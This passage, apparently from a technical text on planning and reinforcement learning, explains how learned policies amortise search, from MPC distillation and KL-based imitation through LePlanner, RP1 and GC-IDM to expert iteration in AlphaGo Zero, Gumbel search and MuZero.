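Searched answers take a lot of computation to produce, but they are easy to copy. A search can also compare very different plans, whereas an objective-based loss follows the local slope and can leave the policy in a poor local minimum. The loss also needs a usable gradient, which the sudden motor penalty above doesn't provide. Engineers typically replace such a penalty with one that grows with the size of the violation. Amos warns that a policy, like a search, can exploit an overly optimistic value function. Regression doesn't avoid this problem, because the policy copies the mistakes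 of a search that exploits the model.

*Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* (Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) compares squared error with a loss built from the planner's own cost. The planner balanced a pole on a moving cart while keeping the position, speed and angle within limits. The cost-based loss is the total cost of taking the policy's output as the first action and then following the best remaining plan. It is a hybrid, because it scores actions by their cost but still needs a new search for every action the policy tries. A version that needs less computation replaces this search with a quadratic approximation around the planner's solution.

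| Training loss | Runs that broke a limit | Average cost | Training batches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 22.5% | 2.27 | 152 |
| Exact cost | 9.0% | 2.31 | 4 |
| Approximate cost | 8.8% | 2.18 | 15 |

The planner itself had an average cost of 1.89. The cost-based losses thus made little difference to the average cost but more than halved the number of runs that broke a limit. Ghezzi and colleagues also found that the policies trained on cost moved the cart more smoothly than the planner did, while the policy trained on squared error approximated the planner's abrupt changes.

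Regression can use recorded actions instead of a search's answers. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) trained a policy for LeWorldModel on the same recordings that had trained the world model. The policy receives the current state, a goal and the number of steps remaining. During training, the goal was a state up to 50 steps later in the same recording, and the policy was trained by squared error to output the action recorded at the current state. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, as long as 1,200 one-second searches.

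In tests on 200 problems per task, this policy had a higher success rate than CEM on all four tasks: 100% against 84.0% for navigating between two rooms, 84.2% against 82.5% on PushT, 98.7% against 67.0% for moving a cube, and 99.7% against 70.3% for reaching a pose with a two-jointed arm. With 50 problems per task, CEM did better on PushT, by 89.3% to 84.7%. The policy used 100 to 130 times less computation per decision. A policy trained to copy CEM would have copied its failures too, so good recordings can be better training material than the results of a mediocre search. Some of the policy's advantage probably came from feedback, because it received a new observation before every command, while CEM committed to 25 commands at a time.

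### When there are several good answers

Squared error has a second weakness, which appears when one state has several good actions. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and the agent can steer around it equally well with a = −1 or a = +1. Anything between −0.5 and +0.5 hits it. A planner based on random sampling may choose the left detour in one search and the right one in the next. If half the answers are −1 and half are +1, the average squared error of an output a is

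½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

This error is lowest at a = 0, where it is 1, compared with 2 for each correct detour, so the policy learns to drive into the obstacle. CEM runs the same risk when it averages its elites, but it can still settle on one side in later rounds, which a policy trained by regression doesn't have.

*LePlanner* (2026) notes that policies that choose an action in a single pass perform worse on tasks involving contact with objects, where the recorded actions differ from one demonstration to another. PushT is such a task, and Nguyen and colleagues' policy had its lowest success rate on it.

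Outputting a distribution over actions, instead of one action, can help. Training then has to make the policy's distribution π resemble the distribution p of the planner's answers, and the usual measure of their difference is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(p‖π) = average, over actions drawn from p, of log p(a) − log π(a)

The policy affects only the second term of the divergence. Training reduces the divergence by raising the log-probability that the policy gives to the planner's actions, so it needs only a record of those actions. But if the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this is the same as minimising squared error, and the mean ends up at 0 again. If the spread is adjustable, the distribution widens to cover both detours, but its centre stays at the obstacle.

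The reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖p), averages over the policy's own actions and heavily penalises any that the planner would almost never choose. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives the example of racing drivers who pass an obstacle on either side. A learner that minimises KL(p‖π) interpolates between the two routes and crashes, while one that minimises KL(π‖p) chooses one route. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that researchers often prefer the reverse divergence for imitation because averaged behaviour can be dangerous.

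The values below assume that the planner's answers cluster tightly around −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Policy | KL(p‖π) | KL(π‖p) | Sampled actions that hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, centred on 0 | 1.6 | 18 | 38% |
| Narrow, centred on +1 | 99 | 0.7 | almost none |

The reverse form, KL(π‖p), can also be used to train a policy without searched answers. If we define the target p as proportional to exp(−Q/λ), the weighting that MPPI uses, minimising this divergence means lowering the policy's average cost while keeping some variety in its actions. Training then needs only the cost, so the method belongs to the objective-based family. Soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, updates its policy this way. However, the policy may settle on the worse of two detours and never try the other.

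### Distilling a planner for simulated robots

Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, tested these ideas on two simulated bodies that are hard to control: a four-legged "ant" with 8 joints and the OP3, a small humanoid robot with 20. Each had to walk forwards, walk backwards and reach a series of target poses. The OP3's target poses came from recordings of human movement, and a new one appeared whenever the robot reached the current one.

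The first experiments used planning without a trained policy. CEM drew its candidates from a plain normal distribution and used the true simulator as its world model. With these candidates, even a perfect model barely helped the OP3 humanoid. CEM scored 10 on its target-pose task, compared with 9 for random actions and about 730 for a successful agent. On the ant's version of the task, CEM scored 400, compared with 197 for random actions and about 650 for a successful agent. These were the best results from a large set of planner settings, with 2,000 candidates and a horizon of 30 steps.

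Next, they drew candidates from a network trained on a successful agent's movements. The network could sense the robot's body but not the target, and scored 36 by itself. Adding sequential Monte Carlo, a planner that draws new actions from the network at every predicted step, raised the score to 178 with the true simulator and 170 with a learned model. Knowing roughly how to move evidently helped more than having a better model, though both scores were still far below 730. Planning lowered the score when the OP3 walked forwards, from 277 for this network alone to 112 with the same planner and the true simulator. The planner had no value function in these tests, and a fall ended the episode.

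Byravan and colleagues then trained policies from scratch. At each step, the agent took either the policy's action or the planner's, with equal probability, and stored the result. The policy learned from this data through an *off-policy* update, which can use actions chosen by something other than the current policy. For each stored state, the algorithm, MPO, samples actions from a recent copy of the policy, scores them with a learned value function, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The planner's actions therefore help train the value function, but the policy never copies them directly.

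On the target-pose tasks, the agent did much better with the planner than an agent trained by MPO alone. Without the planner, however, its policy was only about as good as the one trained by MPO alone. Byravan and colleagues suspect that the planner's data differed too much from the policy's own behaviour. Their remedy was to add imitation to the loss, by also raising the log-probability of the actions that the agent had actually taken:

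J = α · J_MPO + β · J_imitation

Here α and β set the weight of each part, and training raises J. With the added term, the agent learned faster and scored higher than every other variant on the target-pose tasks, both with and without the planner. Imitation alone would have been risky because early in training the planner often can't improve on a random policy, so the policy would copy useless actions.

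The abstract states that distillation caused no "loss of performance". The evidence is learning curves, averaged over four runs on most tasks, rather than a table of final scores. In forward walking, the policy alone matched or exceeded the agent that used the planner, especially on the OP3. When training started with a world model or movement network from another task, the policy alone was again equal or slightly better. However, the agent with the planner used it for only about half its actions, and the policy chose the rest. The evaluation of the policy alone also used its mean action, without the random variation of training, which may explain why it sometimes performed better.

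Imitation also improved the agent that never planned and had only its own past actions to copy, so some of the benefit didn't come from the planner. Byravan and colleagues think imitation stopped the policy's distribution from narrowing too early. Combining planning and imitation still worked best. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) uses a newer version of the combined loss. The method stores the planner's proposed actions with each episode and, after a warm-up period, weights them according to the episode's total reward, so that the policy doesn't copy good and bad plans equally.

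### Acting alone or starting a search

LeCun's trained policy can act alone or supply a *proposal*, an action sequence from which a search begins. To build a proposal, the agent uses the policy to choose an action in the current state, predicts the next state with the world model, and repeats both steps from each predicted state until the end of the plan.

A much larger amortisation gap is acceptable in a policy that proposes plans for search than in one that acts alone, because the search corrects the proposal before the agent moves. In the worked example, suppose the policy proposes −5 and −2.5, at a cost of 62.5. One gradient update with a step size of 0.1 changes the plan to −5.5 and −2.5 and lowers the cost to 60.75, which removes 70% of the gap. Starting from zeros, the search needed three updates to reach a cost this low. An agent that acts on the policy alone keeps the whole gap at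 every decision, and its errors can accumulate over many steps.

When a search samples candidates from a proposal, the proposal only needs to make good actions reasonably likely. The wide distribution in the obstacle example is a bad policy on its own, because 38% of its actions end in a collision. But if a planner draws ten candidates from it, the chance that all ten collide is less than 1 in 10,000, and the planner can discard the ones that do. The wide distribution also covers both detours, so the planner still has an option if a parked car blocks one of them. The narrow distribution is safer when the agent acts without a planner, but it covers only one detour. The better loss therefore depends on whether the agent will act on the policy directly or use it to guide a search.

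Planners can use a proposal in several ways. In Byravan and colleagues' experiments, CEM used the policy only to set the centre of its first round, while sequential Monte Carlo sampled from it throughout the plan. Amos describes two versions of POPLIN, Wang and Ba's 2020 method. One starts CEM from the policy's action sequence. The other has the network produce the actions and uses CEM to search for small changes to the network's parameters, on the theory that most small changes to a trained network produce sensible movements.

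*LeFlow* (2026) uses a generator to propose paths for LeWorldModel. Given the current state and the goal, the generator produces the states in between, and a second network converts each transition into actions. Every generated path ends at the goal by construction, whether or not the actions would lead there. LeFlow therefore runs the actions through the unchanged world model and ranks the candidates by how close the predicted final state is to the goal. This check can detect paths that the actions can't follow, but not errors in the world model itself.

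A bad proposal can be worse than none. When Byravan and colleagues began training on the target-pose task with a movement network from forward walking, the robots learned more slowly and ended with lower scores, especially the OP3. The network had learned such a narrow range of movements from forward walking that the proposals rarely included the ones the task required, even though the new network's share of the proposals grew during training.

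## Learned planners that keep a few steps of search

When a policy proposes plans, a search with fixed rules, such as CEM or gradient descent, usually improves them. A network can also learn to make these improvements. It proposes a plan, the world model predicts the result, and the network uses this prediction to correct the plan. In the systems below, the network makes three to eight corrections before the agent acts.

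The worked example shows why a trained correction can need fewer steps. Gradient descent needed three updates to come close to the best plan, because it adjusts each action by its own gradient alone. If g₀ and g₁ are the gradients for the two actions, a better rule is:

change in a[0] = −0.2g₀ + 0.1g₁
change in a[1] = 0.1g₀ − 0.3g₁

At (0, 0) the gradient is (40, 20), so this rule reaches the best plan, (−6, −2), in one correction. It works equally well from any other plan or position, and for a new target, which changes only the gradient. A policy trained for the target 0 would still move toward 0. A network can learn a rule like this from many planning problems. With a neural world model, the shape of the cost varies from place to place, so one correction is rarely enough.

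### From image codes to actions

Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, developed this idea to narrow the amortisation gap in variational autoencoders. Their network takes an image's current code λ and the gradient of the objective J, and outputs a better code:

λ ← f(λ, ∇J)

The network then runs again on its own output. On several sets of images and text, this gave better results than ordinary encoders.

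*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to control. It replaced the policy in soft actor-critic with a network that revises the mean and spread of the action distribution five times per decision, using the gradient of a learned value function. On a standard set of simulated robots, the new agents matched or outscored ordinary ones on every task. The network was about ten times as efficient as Adam or CEM at improving the action distribution.

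Little of this gain came from better actions, because the amortisation gaps were so small that they had a negligible effect on a trained agent's score. Marino and colleagues think the benefit came mainly from exploration during training, because revisions from different starting points found several good actions for the same state. When they replaced the value function with estimates based on a world model, the network could optimise the new objective without retraining, as in the worked example, and the agent immediately performed as well as one trained with the world model.

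The stronger optimiser also exploited value-function errors more. Soft actor-critic guards against overestimates by using the lower of two value estimates, which equals their mean minus one standard deviation. This wasn't enough for the iterative version, so Marino and colleagues subtracted 2.5 standard deviations instead.

Their network revises only the agent's next action. LePlanner and RP1, both from 2026, revise whole plans.

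### How LePlanner revises a plan

LePlanner uses LeWorldModel without changing it. Its plans have five blocks of five commands each, and it builds them as follows:

1. Encode the last three observations and a picture of the goal.
2. Produce five *plan tokens*, one for each block. A token is a vector of 256 numbers that the network can decode into commands.
3. Decode the tokens and run the commands through the world model, which predicts the state after each block.
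4. For each block, combine the token, the predicted state, the difference between that state and the goal, and the distance to the goal. These are the *consequence features*.
5. Use the features of all five blocks to compute a correction to every token, and add it, scaled by a learned step size.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the plan has had three corrections, then predict its result once more.
7. Execute the first block and plan again.

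Each plan takes 20 predictions, compared with 45,000 for CEM: five for the initial plan and five for each of its three corrected versions. The last five predictions only evaluate the finished plan. The network receives the predicted states directly, so it needs no gradients when the agent acts.

The network is trained with a loss that depends on the predicted distances to the goal. The gradient of this loss passes back through the world model to the network, so this is objective-based training. Every version of the plan contributes to the loss, with later versions weighted more heavily. Training for PushT took about 89 minutes on a laptop GPU.

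The loss also includes a penalty against model exploitation. A separate network estimates how probable each block of commands would be in the recordings, given the recent states. The penalty is zero for any block at or above the 5th percentile of probability among recorded blocks, and grows with the square of the shortfall below that threshold. LePlanner can therefore choose commands that differ from the recorded ones, as long as they aren't too unusual. In a test on PushT, removing the penalty raised the share of unusual blocks from 19% to 65%, but the success rate barely changed, falling from 52% to 50%. There is no evidence that keeping plans closer to familiar actions helped the agent succeed.

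The network was trained to make three corrections. When it made more, the predicted cost kept falling through the fifth correction and rose from the sixth. Model exploitation doesn't explain the rise, because it would have lowered the predicted cost.

### LePlanner's results against CEM

*LePlanner* measures success over 50 trials per task, with goals 25 commands away. Its speedups are in time per episode, relative to CEM on the same graphics processor.

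| Task | Success, replanning every 5 commands | Success, replanning every 25 | Speedup, every 5 | Speedup, every 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | 100% | 100% | 49× | 17× |
| PushT | 94% | 88% | 36× | 7× |
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 18× | 4× |
| OGBench cube | 82% | 92% | 9× | 3× |

The speedups are far smaller than the 2,250-fold reduction in predictions, partly because a graphics processor evaluates many of CEM's candidates at once.

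The abstract gives 98% for PushT, also with replanning every five commands. That figure comes from a different set of 50 trials, the best of eleven sets drawn at random. The average over all eleven was 94.5%, so the 94% in the table is the fairer estimate. The 92% for the cube requires executing whole plans. It is also the highest result from six draws, in which success ranged from 76% to 92%.

With whole plans on PushT, CEM solved 90% of trials and LePlanner 88%, a difference of one trial. This result is inconsistent with the paper's claim that LePlanner had higher success than CEM in every timed comparison. When both replanned every five commands, CEM solved only 34%. In Chen's independent test, LePlanner solved all 16 scenes.

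### Why an earlier version kept postponing arrival

An earlier version of LePlanner succeeded in 88% of PushT trials when it executed whole plans but in only 52% when it replanned after every block, even though frequent replanning should help an agent.

The cause was a training loss that scored the distance to the goal at the end of the plan, which set a fixed deadline. The network learned to arrive in the fifth and last block, even when the goal was only one block away. The agent therefore reaches the goal if it executes the whole plan. But if it replans after one block, the new plan also has five blocks and arrives in the last one, so the agent keeps approaching the goal while postponing its arrival. The paper calls this "horizon-reset procrastination".

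More time didn't help. With limits of 50, 100 and 200 commands, success was 50%, 48% and 50%. The measurements fit a simple formula for the distance D to the goal, in the model's representation, from one replanning to the next:

D[n+1] = 0.579 D[n] + 0.041

Each round removes 42% of the remaining distance but adds 0.041. The two effects balance at D = 0.041/(1 − 0.579) ≈ 0.097, so the agent settles there however many more rounds it runs. The low success rate suggests that this was usually too far from the goal to count as a success.

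The corrected loss uses information already in the recordings. Each training goal is a state that occurred q blocks later in the same recording, with q between 1 and 5. If d[j] is the predicted distance to the goal after block j, the *arrival-and-hold* loss is:

L = d[q] + 0.5 × (average of d[q+1] to d[5])

The first term rewards reaching the goal as soon as the recorded behaviour did, and the other terms reward staying there. If q is 5, only the first term remains. The network does not receive q as an input, so it must infer from the observations and the goal how soon it can get there.

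Here are two plans for a goal one block away:

| Plan | Distance after blocks 1 to 5 | Final distance | Arrival-and-hold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpones arrival | 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023, 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.106 |
| Arrives and stays | 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015, 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

The final distance is the same for both plans, so it gives no reason to prefer prompt arrival. The new loss is almost five times as high for the plan that delays arrival. When the agent replanned after every block, the new loss raised success from 52% to 94% and reduced the distance at which the agent settled to about 0.04. Further tests showed that the arrival term was "the entire fix". The hold term reduced drift after arrival, but that drift had been too small to cause failures on PushT.

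The recorded arrival time may not be the shortest possible, so if the recorded behaviour took a detour, q allows time for it too. CEM also scores only the final distance in these tests, so postponed arrival may explain why its success on PushT fell to 34% with frequent replanning. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

### RP1 learns the rule for revising plans

RP1, the learned planner that Sommer and Schilling built for LeWorldModel and PLDM, is closer to the rule in the worked example. Its network never receives the current state or the goal. It receives only the current plan a, the value v of the predicted final state, and the gradient g of that value with respect to every action:

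a ← clip(a + f(a, v, g))

The clipping keeps actions within 2.5 standard deviations of the average in the recordings. RP1 starts from a plan of zeros and revises it eight times. Including the initial evaluation, this takes nine runs through the world model, or 45 predictions, plus the backward passes for the gradients.

The value function estimates how many steps remain to the goal. Sommer and Schilling train it on recordings with a loss that penalises overestimates more than underestimates, so that it approximates the shortest route in the data instead of the average route. They then train the revision network to lower this estimate through the unchanged world model, without using recorded actions as targets.

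Comparing RP1 with CEM when both use the learned value function shows how much the revision rule contributes. With LeWorldModel and goals 25 steps away, both solved every trial in the two-room task, so the value function alone was enough. With goals 100 steps away, RP1 solved 99.3% and CEM 73.0%. The revision rule clearly mattered for precise reaching with the two-jointed arm, where the value function reduced CEM's success from 80.3% to 63.3% but RP1 reached 95.3%. Sommer and Schilling note that the network can learn when to rely less on the gradient, which might explain part of the difference.

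The cube results need a correction for easy trials, because an agent that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time when goals are 25 steps away. RP1's success rate of 92.7% therefore represents 83% of the possible improvement over doing nothing, and the 80.0% that CEM achieved with the value function represents 55%. High scores for other planners on this task probably need a similar correction.

RP1 planned 13 times as fast as CEM when one planner ran alone on the processor, and 67 times as fast when 50 planners shared it. But engineers must retrain it for each world model and each goal distance. Its training uses only recordings, but choosing when to stop took 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, model and distance, which would be impractical on a physical robot. Sommer and Schilling always executed whole plans, so their results don't show whether RP1 delays reaching the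 goal. They describe a loss that would reward early arrival but did not test it.

### GC-IDM acts in a single pass

Nguyen and colleagues call the policy they trained on LeWorldModel's recordings a *goal-conditioned inverse dynamics model* (GC-IDM). An inverse dynamics model estimates which action leads from one state to another. Their first attempt estimated this action almost perfectly for consecutive states. It planned by following a straight line through the representation from the start to the goal, but solved only 34% of two-room problems because the real path has to curve through the doorway.

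GC-IDM needs no such path, but it does need training on distant goals. When every training goal was the next state, it succeeded 34% of the time in the two-room task and 35% on PushT, compared with 100% and 85% when training goals were up to 50 steps away. A larger network didn't make up the difference.

GC-IDM takes the number of remaining steps as an input. This number counts down as the agent acts, so replanning doesn't reset the deadline. However, someone has to set the deadline in advance, which LePlanner doesn't require. GC-IDM also never checks where its action leads, and its quality depends on the recordings. On PushT, its success rate fell from 94% for goals 5 steps away to 70% for goals 50 steps away. With half the recordings, the success rate was 78%, and it was still rising when all the recordings were used.

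| | GC-IDM | LePlanner | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions per plan | None | 20 | 45, plus gradients |
| Training target | Recorded actions | Low predicted distance to the goal | Low predicted value (steps to the goal) |
| Needs when acting | Steps remaining | World model | World model and value function |
| Main sacrifice | No check on results | Relies on the model's predictions | Retraining for each goal distance |

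GC-IDM solved nearly every problem on the two-room, reaching and cube tasks, which left little or no room for LePlanner's corrections to improve the results. The exception was PushT, where GC-IDM solved 84.2% of problems and LePlanner solved 94.5% on average. The trials weren't identical, but each figure comes from several hundred of them. A few steps of search therefore seem most useful when a task involves long sequences of contact.

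In *Beyond Action Prediction*, Du, Du and colleagues (2026) use the world model without correcting the plan. Their system, HIJP, predicts an action from the current state and the goal, predicts the next state, and repeats this five times. They train the encoder, world model and inverse model together, so the predicted actions also have to produce the right next states. On PushT with goals 75 steps away, HIJP succeeded in 42% of trials, against 12% for LeWorldModel with CEM. With goals 25 steps away, LeWorldModel with CEM did better, succeeding in 88% of trials against 80% for HIJP.

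Many of these comparisons may make search look weaker than it is. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* that CEM usually samples the five commands in each block independently, so they largely cancel out. The block's average command then has a spread of only 0.45, compared with 0.89 in PushT's recordings. When they had CEM choose one command per block and hold it for all five steps, failures across three other world models fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 trials. The search therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures, although given the statistical uncertainty the figure could be as low as 38%. The same change might narrow the learned planners' lead in success with LeWorldModel, but they would still be faster, because the modified CEM evaluates just as many candidates as before.

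## Letting the policy and the search improve each other

A policy that copies search results usually ends up no better than the search. But if the policy also guides the next search, that search can find better actions, which then serve as better training examples. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this cycle *expert iteration*. The search is the "expert" and the policy network is the "apprentice":

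1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position, guided by the apprentice, and returns a distribution over moves.
3. Training adjusts the apprentice to predict these distributions.
4. The improved apprentice guides the expert in the next round.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The first apprentice learned from an unguided search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move. Playing without search, it won 87 of 162 games against that search. When the same network guided the search, the guided version won 97% of games against the unguided one. Guidance halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of simulations without guidance gave a win rate of only 56%. In later rounds, apprentices playing alone comfortably beat the experts from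 earlier in training.

### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero

Five months later, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used the same method, developed independently. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that outputs a probability for each move and a value that predicts the winner. The program trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself, without any human games. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

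AlphaGo Zero uses *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. In each position s, the simulation follows the move a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value the search has found after this move, so higher is better here. P is the network's probability for the move, called the *prior*. N(s, a) counts the simulations that have followed the move, N(s) is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The prior term directs simulations to moves with a high prior but few visits, and it shrinks as a move is visited more. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search includes the result in the average for every move along the path. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

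Suppose a position has three moves whose values stay fixed during the search. The constant c is 1, Q is 0 for unvisited moves, and the first simulation goes to the move with the highest prior. Ten simulations give the visits below. Each move's share of the visits becomes its training target, and if the network learns these shares exactly, they become the priors for a second search.

| Move | Value | Initial policy | Visits in first search | New policy | Visits in second search | Next policy |
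|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 50% | 3 | 30% | 1 | 10% |
| B | 0.4 | 30% | 6 | 60% | 9 | 90% |
| C | 0.2 | 20% | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% |

The policy's average value rises from 0.21 to 0.29 and then to 0.37. The second search reaches a higher value with the same ten simulations because it starts from a better prior.

The network trains on both the visit shares π and the game's winner z, which is +1 or −1. Apart from a small penalty on large network weights, its loss is

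(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where v is the predicted value and p the predicted policy. Visit shares contain more information than the chosen move alone, because they show when two moves were almost equally good. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues trained one network on visit shares and another on chosen moves. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the network trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger. Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

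In the table's second search, move C gets no visits, so the policy learns never to play it, even if its estimated value was too low. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes 25% random noise into the priors for the current position, which gives every move some chance of a visit. Silver and colleagues also had each new network play 400 games against the best one so far, and used the new network to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of those 400.

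### When the improvement is real

Researchers designed the selection formula by hand, without a proof that the resulting visit shares would be a better policy. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) supplied part of the missing theory in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They showed that the visit shares approximate the distribution y that maximises

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P‖y)

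This objective rewards high-value moves and penalises distance from the prior. The penalty's weight λ is c√N/(k + N), where k is the number of possible moves and N the number of simulations. It shrinks as the search continues, so the result depends more on the values and less on the prior. In the example, λ is 0.24 after ten simulations, and the exact solution is 28% for A, 57% for B and 15% for C. The actual visit shares were 30%, 60% and 10%.

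According to the search's own estimates, the exact solution has an average value at least as high as the prior's. Keeping the prior incurs no penalty, so a different distribution can be the solution only if its higher average value makes up for its penalty. But the visit shares only approximate this solution. Grill and colleagues proved that, if the solution stays constant during the search, no move's share differs from it by more than (k − 1)/(k + N), where k is the number of possible moves and N is the number of simulations. In practice, the solution changes as the value estimates change. The bound is also weak for short searches. Go has up to 362 possible moves, so the bound is 0.18 after 1,600 simulations but 0.88 after 50, which barely constrains a probability.

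Short searches also cause problems in practice. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution in search, training and acting. On the video game Ms. Pacman, this clearly helped with 5 simulations per move, mainly because it gave the policy better training targets. With 24 or more, the two versions performed about equally well.

### Learning from two simulations

Even the exact solution needs a value for every move, and a very short search can't visit them all. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the same priors as above, in which A and B are worth 0 and C is worth 1. The policy alone has an average value of 0.2. A search with time for only the two most probable moves tries A and B, misses C, and gets a value of 0, so training on its result would make the policy worse.

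Their remedy samples the moves to search:

1. Add a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's prior.
2. Search the n moves with the highest totals.
3. Add an increasing function of each searched move's value to its total, and choose the highest.

Because step 1 uses the Gumbel distribution, the move with the highest total in that step is a random draw from the policy. The search always includes that move, and step 3 can replace it only with a move of equal or higher value, because the replacement started with a lower total. On average, the chosen move is therefore at least as good as one drawn from the policy. In the example, C is among the two searched moves 49% of the time, so the average value can rise from 0.2 to as much as 0.49.

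The guarantee holds only if the values of the searched moves are correct. In the training target, Danihelka and colleagues give each unsearched move the policy's average value, so that it is neither favoured nor penalised for lack of evidence. When values are uncertain, their search spreads its simulations over up to 16 sampled moves and repeatedly drops the worse half.

On a 9×9 Go board, agents using the ordinary search learned nothing with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while those using the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version was at least as strong as the original, so the fix matters most when there are few simulations. *MiniZero* (2023) reports that extra simulations can improve the Gumbel version too. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) applies the method outside games, using it to guide an exact solver for combinatorial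 optimisation, where the number of options is often large compared with the search budget.

### Inexact values and inexact copies

Value networks always make some errors, so the condition in the Gumbel proof never holds exactly. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, derive an update that takes the uncertainty into account. It starts from each action's estimated *advantage*, which is how much better the action seems than the policy's average. It then multiplies this advantage by

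τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ is the uncertainty of the estimate and τ is the typical size of a real advantage. If τ is 0.2, an apparent advantage of 0.2 counts as 0.16 when σ is 0.1, but only as 0.04 when σ is 0.4. The policy therefore changes less on weak evidence. Tests with the Gumbel version of AlphaZero, on 9×9 Go and chess, showed better overall performance. The derivation assumes that errors average out to zero, so it offers no protection against a network that consistently overrates one kind of position.

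The policy also has to represent what the search found. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) identifies a problem with policies that output a normal distribution over continuous actions, such as joint movements. The search picks the best of several sampled actions, which is rarely at the centre of the distribution. Training the policy to make that action more likely shifts the centre towards it, but also widens the distribution if the action is more than one standard deviation from the centre. When value increases steadily in one direction, the best of 16 samples lies beyond one standard deviation about 94% of the time. The policy can therefore become less precise even though every search found a better action.

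The paper's solution divides each joint's range of movement into bins and gives each bin a probability, much like the moves in a board game. The search runs several rounds in each state and always keeps the best action found so far. This doesn't guarantee a better policy, because the value estimates may later change. The method had the best overall results of those compared on two standard collections of simulated control tasks, including humanoid robots. BMPC (bootstrapped model predictive control) also brings expert iteration to continuous control.

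### MuZero and reanalysis

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the rules of Go, so it always predicts the next position correctly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its own model. An encoder turns observations into an internal state. A second network predicts the next internal state and the reward for a given action, and a third outputs a policy and a value for each state. MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, in Go, chess and shogi, and outperformed previous methods on Atari video games.

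Training takes a stretch of recorded experience and runs the model through the same actions for several steps. At each step, it compares three predictions with the record:

- the predicted reward with the actual reward
- the predicted policy with the visit shares from the search
- the predicted value with the rewards over the next n steps plus the search's value estimate for the state after them

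MuZero's internal state can leave out anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or the policy, because the model isn't trained to reconstruct the screen or the board.

The stored visit shares become outdated as the network improves. *Reanalysis* searches the old states again with the latest network and uses the results as new targets. In the three-move example, the first search trains the policy to choose B 60% of the time. Searching the position again after training raises the target to 90% without another game. The data-efficient version of MuZero used fresh searches for 80% of its policy updates.

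*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) made the share of reanalysed targets adjustable. With a high share, the agent needs little new experience, and if all targets are reanalysed, it can learn entirely from recordings. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) built on this method with EfficientZero, an agent for learning from small amounts of play. But reanalysis can improve targets only for states already in the recordings, so the agent still has to act to discover what happens elsewhere.

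### Search for learning and search for acting

Silver and colleagues measured how much search still added after training, using a larger AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days. With five seconds of search per move, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, which always chose its most probable move after a single pass, was rated 3,055. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Training had still made the network alone almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had used search on 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion.

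This comparison can't show how much search contributed during training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the two effects by switching off different uses of search in MuZero. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

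| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from using search during training, which provided better targets and led the agent to more useful states. After training, search made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a two-part pendulum. AlphaGo Zero's huge gain from search is therefore not typical. Chess networks trained to play without search provide a separate test of how much a policy can absorb.

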